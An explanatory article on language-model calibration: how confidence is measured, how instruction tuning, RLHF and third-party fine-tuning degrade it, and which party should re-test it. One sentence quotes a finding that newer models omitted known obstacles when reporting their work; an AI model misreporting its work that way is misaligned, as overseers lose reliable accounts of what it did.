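# Who must re-verify a model's calibration after third parties fine-tune it

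## Calibration, fine-tuning and the parties involved

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Organisations rely on this property when they decide which answers a person needs to check. For example, an insurance firm uses a model to answer customers' questions about their policies. Software accepts every answer with a confidence of 80% or more and passes the rest to staff. After some months, the firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on the firm's past correspondence. The answers improve, but the firm keeps the 80% threshold without checking whether answers given at 80% confidence are still correct 80% of the time.

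When a model is calibrated, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so if a gate accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence, at least 80% of the accepted answers should be right. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) built a confidence gate around a small open model, then kept its threshold fixed while changing the questions. On questions like those used to train the confidence scorer, 95% of the accepted answers were right. On six unfamiliar question sets, the share fell to 88%, partly because the model itself got fewer of those questions right.

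The model stayed the same in that experiment. Fine-tuning changes the model too, and *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that it can shift confidence scores in either direction. Some systems fine-tune routinely. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) describes software that marks students' short answers, accepts the grades above a confidence threshold, sends the rest to human graders, and then fine-tunes the model on their corrections.

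### What calibration is, and how it differs from accuracy

The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Calibration is perfect when

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

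The formula means that, among all the answers a model gives at any level of confidence, the share that are right equals that level. No real system meets this condition exactly, and a test on a finite number of answers can only estimate how close a system comes. The probability in the formula is also defined over a particular population of questions, so a model can be calibrated on school examination questions and poorly calibrated on insurance claims.

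Accuracy is separate from calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check because they are all the same.

The two properties can move in opposite directions. Suppose the insurance firm handles 1,000 questions a day. Before fine-tuning, 500 answers clear the threshold and 450 of these are right; of the 500 that go to staff, 250 are right. Overall accuracy is 70%. After fine-tuning, 900 answers clear the threshold and 702 are right, along with 40 of the 100 that go to staff. Accuracy has risen to about 74%. But the accepted answers are now right only 78% of the time, below what the firm was counting on, and the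 number of wrong answers going out unchecked has risen from 50 a day to 198. Anyone who tested accuracy alone would have called the fine-tuning a success. (A shift the other way, towards too little confidence, does less harm to customers but fills the staff's day with answers that were fine.)

These figures are invented, but the pattern is real. Guo and colleagues observed it late in the training of an image classifier, when its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of its probabilities got worse.

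### Where the confidence figure comes from

Somebody has to choose a confidence signal for a language model, because the model has no single built-in number for how likely an answer is to be correct. There are three common families of signals.

**Token probabilities.** A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence:

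$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the answer's tokens in order, so each probability depends on the tokens already written. Long answers get tiny products, so researchers often take the $n$-th root to make answers of different lengths comparable. The result measures how likely the model was to produce that wording. This is related to correctness but not the same, since a correct answer may have a dozen equally good wordings that split the probability. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also notes that someone who uses a model only through a company's interface may not have access to these probabilities.

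**Stated confidence** is a percentage, or a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", that the model gives when prompted. This method works with almost any model, but the values can be coarse. The small model that Alves and Vermeersch used gave only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, which leaves few places to put a threshold.

**Agreement among repeated answers** is one measure of a model's confidence. If the model answers the same question ten times and eight answers agree, the confidence is 0.8. Each extra run costs money, and the model can repeat the same mistake all ten times.

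These signals come from different processes, so one can be calibrated while another is not. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured several of them on the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. When they asked whether a given option was correct and read off the probability of the token "true", the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.027. The gap was 0.173 when they asked for a percentage and 0.275 when they asked for a phrase. A claim that this model "is well calibrated" would therefore be true or false depending on which signal it refers to.

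Even a single confidence signal can vary with how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text placed before it when they computed its token probability. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set they tested, this change alone reversed whether token probability or stated confidence appeared better calibrated.

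A threshold therefore belongs to a particular model and a particular signal. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), a comparison of human and machine labelling, GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold at 0.9 would have sent all of its labels to human reviewers. Gemini Flash put more than 91% of its labels at 0.7 or higher, and its confidence scores below 0.9 barely distinguished sound labels from unsound ones.

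### Two measures: ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common summary. The tester sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, usually ten groups of equal width, compares average confidence with actual accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

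$B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ groups, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $N$ is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. The other forty have a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, so their accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. This may look small, but a firm that accepted the sixty high-confidence answers would expect six errors and get twelve.

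ECE has known weaknesses. The result depends on where the tester draws the group boundaries, and in a group with few answers, chance alone can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE also does not measure whether confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If all 100 answers above had the same confidence of 0.72, which is their overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero, but the confidence scores would not help identify which answers were correct.

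The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence given and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. For the original 100 answers the score is 0.198. For the version with 0.72 on everything it is about 0.202, slightly worse, although its ECE is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer the Brier score in this respect, because only honest probabilities minimise it. The drawback is that it mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a poor score does not show which of them is at fault.

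The difference matters for gates like the insurance firm's. Of the signals Alves and Vermeersch tried, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of just 0.07 but was nearly useless for picking out the right answers. A scorer they trained on the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22 but picked them out far better. They could fix the scorer's scale with a simple adjustment, but no such adjustment could make the stated confidence rank the answers better.

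### How a model reaches its user

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue text but is not very good at answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a pre-trained model the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model adds George W. Bush, then continues with loosely related fragments of web text.

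Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Instruction tuning is SFT in which the inputs are requests and the outputs are good replies, so the model learns to answer in the form people expect.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described this method for InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Post-training makes models more useful, but instruction-tuned versions tend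 to be worse calibrated than the pre-trained models they came from, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in all three model families they tested.

Customers can also fine-tune the model themselves. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers three kinds of fine-tuning (*Customize your model to improve its performance for your use case*): supervised training on labelled examples, reinforcement training against a scoring rule that the customer writes, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Fine-tuning need not take much data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. It typically costs under 1% as much as the original training, according to research cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). So a firm with a modest budget can alter a model that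 took a large laboratory months to build and test.

### Three parties, two supply chains

The *base developer* trains and releases the original model. "Base" here means only that others build on the model, which has often already been through instruction tuning and RLHF. The *fine-tuner* is a third party that trains the released model further. European Union guidance calls this party a "downstream modifier". Williams and colleagues use "downstream developers" for a wider group that also includes people who build software around the model without changing its weights. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the resulting system in its own work.

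A changed model can reach the deployer by two routes. In the open-weight chain, the base developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The fine-tuner trains a copy on its own or rented machines and uses it, sells it, or uploads it for others. The base developer may never learn of this. Williams and colleagues report more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. A deployer may well use a model that several strangers have fine-tuned in turn.

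In the API chain, the customer uses the model through an interface that lets one program call another, and the weights stay on a company's servers. The customer uploads training examples, the company runs the training, and the customer gets access to the changed model. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, such as hate and illicit advice, and blocks models that fail. Calibration is not one of the categories, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations.

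The company that runs the fine-tuning servers may not have developed the base model. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several of Meta's Llama models as well as Amazon's own Nova models. The Llama models are open-weight, so customers can fine-tune the same model through Bedrock or download it and do so themselves.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company is ending self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and to inactive customers in July, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so for some time firms will be using fine-tuned models that they can no longer retrain at OpenAI.

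One company can fill two roles. Amazon develops Nova and hosts other developers' models. The insurance firm is both fine-tuner and deployer, so it at least knows both the training data and the threshold. If it had bought the fine-tuned model from a software vendor, the firm might know only the threshold, and the vendor only the training data.

Whichever chain it used, the firm now runs a different model from the one measured for any calibration figure published at release. Someone would have to measure calibration again to find out whether the figure still holds. Does the law or a contract require any of the three parties to do this? If the choice were open, which of them should do it?

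## What a calibration claim made at release covers

A developer's published calibration figure covers one version of a model, measured in one way on one set of questions. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy for two versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the pre-trained version and 0.074, about ten times as high, for the post-trained version, although the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

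OpenAI called the pre-trained GPT-4 model, which had a calibration error of 0.007, "highly calibrated", but customers never received that version. Anyone who repeated the phrase about GPT-4 in 2023 was therefore describing a model they couldn't buy. The system card in the same document describes two later versions: "GPT-4-early", which OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, and "GPT-4-launch", which it tuned further for helpfulness and harmlessness and then released. The calibration plot labels the post-trained model only as "ppo", the name of a reinforcement learning algorithm, so it is unclear whether the error of 0.074 belongs to GPT-4-launch or to another post-trained version.

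The product also changed after launch. OpenAI told customers that requests for "gpt-4" would automatically go to newer versions unless they specified "gpt-4-0314", which it promised to support for only three months. The system card put customers' own fine-tuning "explicitly out of scope".

### A checklist for reading a claim

A reader needs eight pieces of information to know what a calibration claim covers. The last column shows how much of this OpenAI gave with its GPT-4 plot.

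| Item | What a usable claim states | OpenAI's GPT-4 plot |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | The version tested, its settings and any correction applied to its confidence | "Pre-trained" and "post-trained", with no version number |
| Confidence signal | Token probabilities, stated confidence or agreement among answers | Token probabilities of the letters A to D |
| Prompt and chat template | All the text placed around the question | Not stated |
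| Task | What the model had to produce | A choice among four options |
| Population of questions | Where the questions came from and how the tester chose them | "A subset" of MMLU |
| Metric | ECE, Brier score or another, and which answers it counts | ECE, with all four options counted |
| Grouping of answers | The number of groups and their boundaries | Grouped by confidence, boundaries not stated |
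| Sample size | The number of answers in total and in each group | Not stated |

The claim no longer applies if a user changes any of these. Calibration may get worse, stay the same or even improve, but the user can't tell which from the published figure.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Checkpoints from one family can differ a good deal in calibration, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found for three versions of the open-weight model Mistral 7B, so a model's name alone doesn't identify which checkpoint a calibration claim covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its comparison values for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers of clinical models document a hash, a short fingerprint computed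 from a file, for each checkpoint. A hospital can then confirm that the file it downloaded is the one the developer tested.

A calibration claim also depends on the settings used in testing. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and its capability tests at the highest. Both sets of results appear under one model name, but a calibration figure measured at either setting would leave the other untested.

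The developer also has to state in the claim whether it corrected the confidence values before measuring them. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek model, R1-7B, on rating how emotionally arousing a text was. The model's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.334, which fell to 0.019 after a correction fitted on 1,000 labelled examples. A developer could truthfully publish either number, but someone who downloads the weights without the correction gets the first.

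The same experiment shows why a calibration claim has to specify the confidence signal. Before correction, the ECE was 0.464 for the model's stated confidence and 0.819 for the probability it assigned to its answer being true. The second signal was the worst in this experiment, although it was the best of those that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared on the pre-trained Llama 3.1 70B.

A prompt includes more than the question. Chat models receive each message inside a chat template, a fixed frame of markers and text that identifies the speaker, and many companies add their own instructions. Kim and Kang's experiment showed how far the preceding text can move a token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) audited 15 small open-weight models on five benchmarks with five versions of the prompt, and measured calibration separately for each combination of model, benchmark and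 prompt. On this approach, a model's calibration is defined only for a particular benchmark and prompt.

The task used to test calibration limits a claim the most. OpenAI could measure GPT-4's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to four answer letters because the questions were multiple choice. The insurance firm's model writes paragraphs, so somebody has to decide what counts as its confidence and what counts as a correct answer. The calibration test in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also worked only where the model could score each option.

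That study also tested a different population of questions, from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. For its predecessor, GPT-3.5, the share was 55%. This suggests that GPT-4 is well calibrated on medical exam questions, but the finding doesn't extend to patients' informal descriptions of their symptoms.

How the tester picks questions from a population can matter as much as the population itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), GPT-4o answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of a subset of 336. The researchers had chosen the subset to spread evenly across levels of confidence, which raised the share of hard questions. This kind of selection should hardly change accuracy at each level of confidence, but it can change the ECE, because the ECE weights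 each group by its size.

The name of the metric can hide a choice about which answers to count. OpenAI's plot groups the probabilities of all four options, including the ones the model did not choose. Suppose a model always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.90 and is right 80% of the time. The gap for the chosen option is 0.10. The other three options share the remaining 0.10 of probability, about 0.033 each, and each turns out to be correct about 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.033. Over all four options:

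$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.10) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.033) \approx 0.05$$

This is half the error in the answers a user would see. OpenAI's 0.074 may therefore understate the error in GPT-4's chosen answers, and it isn't directly comparable with an ECE that counts only those answers.

Grouping answers by confidence can hide calibration error. For example, a model might give 50 answers with a confidence of 0.82, of which 46 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.98, of which 44 are right. In a single group from 0.8 to 1.0, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the same answers are split into two groups at 0.9, each group has a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.10. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that testers rarely justify their choice of groups.

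Small samples tend to raise the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at a confidence of 0.8, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 0.07 between confidence and accuracy. With 2,000 answers, the average gap falls to about 0.007. These numbers are close to OpenAI's two figures by coincidence. A reader who sees an ECE of 0.07 without a sample size can't tell whether it comes from miscalibration or a small sample.

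A developer can settle many of these questions by publishing each test question with the model's confidence and whether its answer was right. Anyone can then regroup the answers or compute another metric. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), an independent check of one model's published figures, found no such record for the headline numbers, so it ran the model and released 2,000 individual predictions.

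Fine-tuning always changes the first item on the checklist, since it produces a new checkpoint. Other items often change too. The insurance firm, for example, has the model answer its customers' questions in free text, presumably with its own prompt.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI's 2023 plot did not start a habit. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model and its test results) for recent releases in nine model families:

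- GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS, from OpenAI
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic
- Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3, from Google
- Llama 3, from Meta
- Qwen3, from Alibaba
- DeepSeek V3.2, from DeepSeek
- OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI

All nine reported results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. None reported calibration.

The review is presented as an illustration, not a complete survey, and it acknowledges that it may have missed isolated cases. It appears in a position paper that argues for more calibration reporting, so the reviewers also had a reason to notice absences. But the documents are public and searchable, and a single published figure would have refuted the finding for that model. The finding also fits a broader pattern in model documentation. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of many model cards in which the evaluation and limitations sections were often missing or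 incomplete.

The review does not cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4, Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4, so we can't assume its finding applies to them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has chapters on health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability, but none of the headings in those chapters mentions calibration. The chapters may still cover it, since OpenAI's GPT-4 calibration plot appeared in a section on limitations without its own heading.

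Release documents contain scores that a reader could mistake for measures of calibration. A hallucination score counts false statements and an abstention score counts how often a model declines to answer, but neither compares the model's confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose two models each get 10% of their answers wrong, and one gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 while the other gives every answer 0.99. Their hallucination rates are identical, but the first has an expected calibration error of zero and the second has an error of 0.09.

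Tests of honesty are even less closely related to calibration. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. That matters to anyone who relies on a model's account of a finished task, but it doesn't help the insurance firm set a threshold.

The word "calibration" can mislead. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty and explains it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model could do well on that by declining hard questions, without stating a numerical confidence that someone could check against its accuracy.

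### When there is no first measurement

None of the nine releases in the review came with a calibration figure from the developer, so fine-tuners have no figure to re-verify. For these releases, a rule that told fine-tuners to "confirm that published calibration still holds" would require nothing of them.

The insurance firm can find out whether its 80% threshold still works by testing the model it now runs, so a missing release figure doesn't excuse any fine-tuner from testing. But without that figure, if the firm finds that only 78% of accepted answers are right, it can't tell whether its own fine-tuning caused the shortfall or the original model was already overconfident on insurance questions. In the first case it would have reason to change the training data, and in the second to choose another model or complain to the developer.

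The firm could also test the original model, if it still has access to it. This would give a better comparison than any release figure, since both tests would use the firm's own questions and prompt. A published claim would still save the firm work by providing a tested method to copy, and it would let buyers compare models before paying to fine-tune one.

Publishing calibration scores would take developers little extra work for many of the tests they already run. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard metrics need only a confidence value for each answer and whether it was correct, and most current benchmarks supply both. They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Calibration is harder to measure for free-text answers because researchers haven't agreed on how to define confidence or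 correctness for them.

A bare score in an extra column would not be enough, however, because a developer could pick the checkpoint, signal and grouping that gave the most flattering result. OpenAI's two GPT-4 figures show how much the checkpoint alone can matter. A duty to re-test a developer's claim therefore depends on an earlier duty for the developer to measure the checkpoint it actually releases and publish the result in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

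## How instruction tuning and RLHF change calibration

Base models are usually better calibrated than the chat models that developers make from them. OpenAI's two GPT-4 figures suggested this in 2023, but they covered one model and did not separate the possible causes. Developers of open-weight models often publish both the base and the finished version, so anyone can run the same test on both. Most such tests have found a loss of calibration, though its size varies widely and some measurements found an improvement.

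The loss of calibration matters to third parties because they may either instruction-tune a base model or further train a finished chat model.

### Six models before and after instruction tuning

Earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so readers couldn't tell whether the training or the format caused poor calibration. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published a comparison designed to separate the two effects. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open-weight families on MMLU questions in three setups: the base model with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned model with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat template. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the answer letter.

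| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0664 | 0.1176 | 0.1666 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0572 | 0.0796 | 0.1087 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0425 | 0.2395 | 0.2415 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.0397 | 0.1134 | 0.1373 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0619 | 0.3835 | 0.4214 | 49% | 58% |
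| Gemma 3 27B | 0.1028 | 0.2226 | 0.2453 | 73% | 74% |

Instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with instruction tuning and another 1.1 with the template, but the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, got worse at both steps.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Qwen3 4B started with one of the lowest errors in the group, 0.0425, and ended at 0.2415. If all of that error was overconfidence, the tuned model's average confidence was about 97%, but it was right 73% of the time. A gate set at 80%, like the insurance firm's, would let most of its answers through. Llama 3.1 70B started slightly worse, at 0.0572, and ended at only 0.1087. Good calibration in a base model is therefore a poor guide to the calibration of the chat model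 made from it. In each family, the larger model's error rose about half as much as the smaller one's, or less, so size seems to help, but three pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the ECE as counting all four options, but the values look too large for that. If Gemma 3 4B assigned 100% probability to every answer it chose and was right 58% of the time, its ECE would be about 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over the chosen answers alone. The table gives 0.42, so the figures appear to describe only the chosen answers, which are the ones a confidence gate acts on.

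"Instruction-tuned" here means the version that the developer released for chat, after whatever mix of supervised training and reinforcement learning it used. The comparison shows that post-training as a whole caused most of the damage to calibration, and the template less, but it can't show which training stage caused it.

### Stated confidence and a model's own answers

Calibration also worsened when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models about their confidence. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and recorded the probability of "true", a percentage and a phrase. ECE was higher for the tuned model in its chat template than for the base model in all 18 combinations of model and signal. Averaged over the six models, it rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for "true", from 0.39 to 0.61 for the percentage and from 0.34 to 0.50 for the phrase. The template's own effect was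 less consistent than before, and it lowered ECE in 6 of the 18 cases.

These errors don't predict how large a deployed system's errors will be. Three of every four options in the test were wrong, so a model that assigns high confidence to every option gets a very large error. A deployed model usually rates only the answer it has picked, which is right much more often.

The researchers then tested whether it matters who appears to have given the answer. They put the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked the model for its confidence in it. Confidence was higher for the assistant's answer by an average of 16 points with the "true" signal, 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. ECE was also higher, by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. Since only one of the four options can be right, their confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the signal, the total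 averaged between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's message and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the better-known tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. Part of the gap in the percentage test may come from wording, because moving the answer also changed the question from "your answer" to "the answer". But the bias also appeared on mathematics problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it with all three signals. It was weaker in the two verbal signals for Llama 3.1 70B on the main test, where moving the answer changed their ECE by less than 0.03.

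The finding suggests a remedy: paste the model's answer into a user message before asking the model how likely that answer is to be right. This needs no training or access to the weights, but it produces a different signal, so a firm that adopts it has to set its threshold again.

### Reward models that favour confident answers

One explanation for the overconfidence is RLHF's reward model, which learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them. Those answers rarely include a stated confidence, so the reward model doesn't learn to favor high confidence only when the answer is good.

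Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models score stated confidence. They took answers from a standard dataset that pairs good answers with bad ones, and added a random confidence rating, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. If stating high confidence raises the score of any answer, reinforcement learning teaches the language model to state it on every answer.

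Two pairs of released models fit this account. On common-sense questions, the versions before RLHF stated a range of confidence levels, while the versions after it stated mostly high ones. A similar penalty seems to apply to hedged wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that an open reward model scored plain wording at 4.03, wording with a confident phrase at 0.82 and wording with a hedge at −1.86. Training with that reward model would therefore push a model towards plain assertion, without hedges or emphasis.

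It is less clear that this bias makes ECE worse. Leng and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF degraded calibration, but their results are mixed. They trained two instruction-tuned models further and tested each on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of the 12 tests. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257, while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If all the error was overconfidence, average stated confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%, so ECE fell because the model became more accurate, not because it became less confident. When Mistral 7B answered without step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy hardly changed, and ECE rose on five of the six question sets, though by less than 0.02 each time.

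Leng and colleagues also propose two repairs. One trains the reward model further, so that it scores high confidence above low on good answers and below it on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer with its confidence statement removed, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 and one that scores a point below loses 0.8. On the common-sense questions, this version of RLHF left Llama 3 8B with an ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.173 for the standard version, at about the same accuracy. But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly any better. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the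 right answer had the higher confidence about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so this version would be a modest gain for a gate.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward schemes on small Qwen and Gemma models. Rewards that more strongly favoured overconfidence generally produced more overconfident models, while two schemes based on the Brier score left Qwen 2.5 3B well calibrated. The main exception was a Qwen 3 model that often failed to format its answers correctly. A third party's choice of reward can therefore affect a model's calibration even when the third party doesn't intend it to.

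### Preference collapse

Reward bias explains why a model might state high confidence, but not why the unstated probabilities it assigns to answer letters also become too extreme. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the extreme probabilities to preference collapse, in which a model trained on human preferences comes to favour the preferred answer far more strongly than people do.

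The standard RLHF objective shows how this can happen. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model has learned this share correctly, and the starting model was equally likely to give either answer. In the usual model of preferences, the difference in reward between the answers is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and full optimisation leads to

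$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model's probability for each answer. If 70% of people prefer A and $\beta$ is 1, the ratio is 7 to 3, the same as among people. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it is about 4,800 to 1, and the model almost never gives B. Actual training usually stops before this point, but the pull is in the same direction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative that trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, aims at the same optimum.

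According to Xiao and colleagues, this tendency then spreads to questions outside the preference training. Given options A to D, the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. Its confidence is therefore high whether the answer is right or wrong, which shows up as miscalibration in the tests above.

The account is plausible, but their evidence for the cause is indirect. They studied four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, chosen because each had gone through RLHF or DPO and was notably poorly calibrated. They did not use Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. So the experiments can't show how often preference training leads to collapse.

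Their proposed fix is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct letter as the desired output. On held-out questions from the same sources, ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose by one to four points. On science questions from a source not used in training, ECE fell from 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069. Their explanation is that knowledge of the subject lowers the model's confidence in wrong answers much more than it raises confidence in right ones.

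When Xiao and colleagues also trained on the text of the questions, accuracy on the familiar sources reached about 90% in one test, but calibration was poor. They then added a training term that groups the training questions by the model's confidence and pulls that confidence towards each group's accuracy. This lowered ECE to between 0.047 and 0.099, with accuracy between 60% and 85%. These models were more accurate than those with the lighter training on the familiar sources, but about equally accurate on the unfamiliar science questions.

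Xiao and colleagues describe this as a boundary between two regimes. Below a certain accuracy, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and above it the two goals conflict. The boundary follows from their definitions, since they set it at the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model could achieve. They acknowledge that its location for a given type of model is unknown, so a fine-tuner can't use it to predict a result. In practice, a short and a long run on the same material can leave a model in very different states.

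### Why some tests find less harm

Studies disagree partly because they examined different stages of training. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained Meta's original LLaMA 7B themselves, so they could measure calibration after each step. Instruction tuning generally harmed calibration, and longer training harmed it more. Subsequent RLHF did no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data.

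This result shows that supervised training can be enough to cause the loss of calibration, but it doesn't rule out harm from heavier preference training than Zhu and colleagues tested. Their model had already lost calibration during instruction tuning, before RLHF began. They also ran RLHF with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, and they had found that LoRA limits the damage during instruction tuning. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the answers for their reward model.

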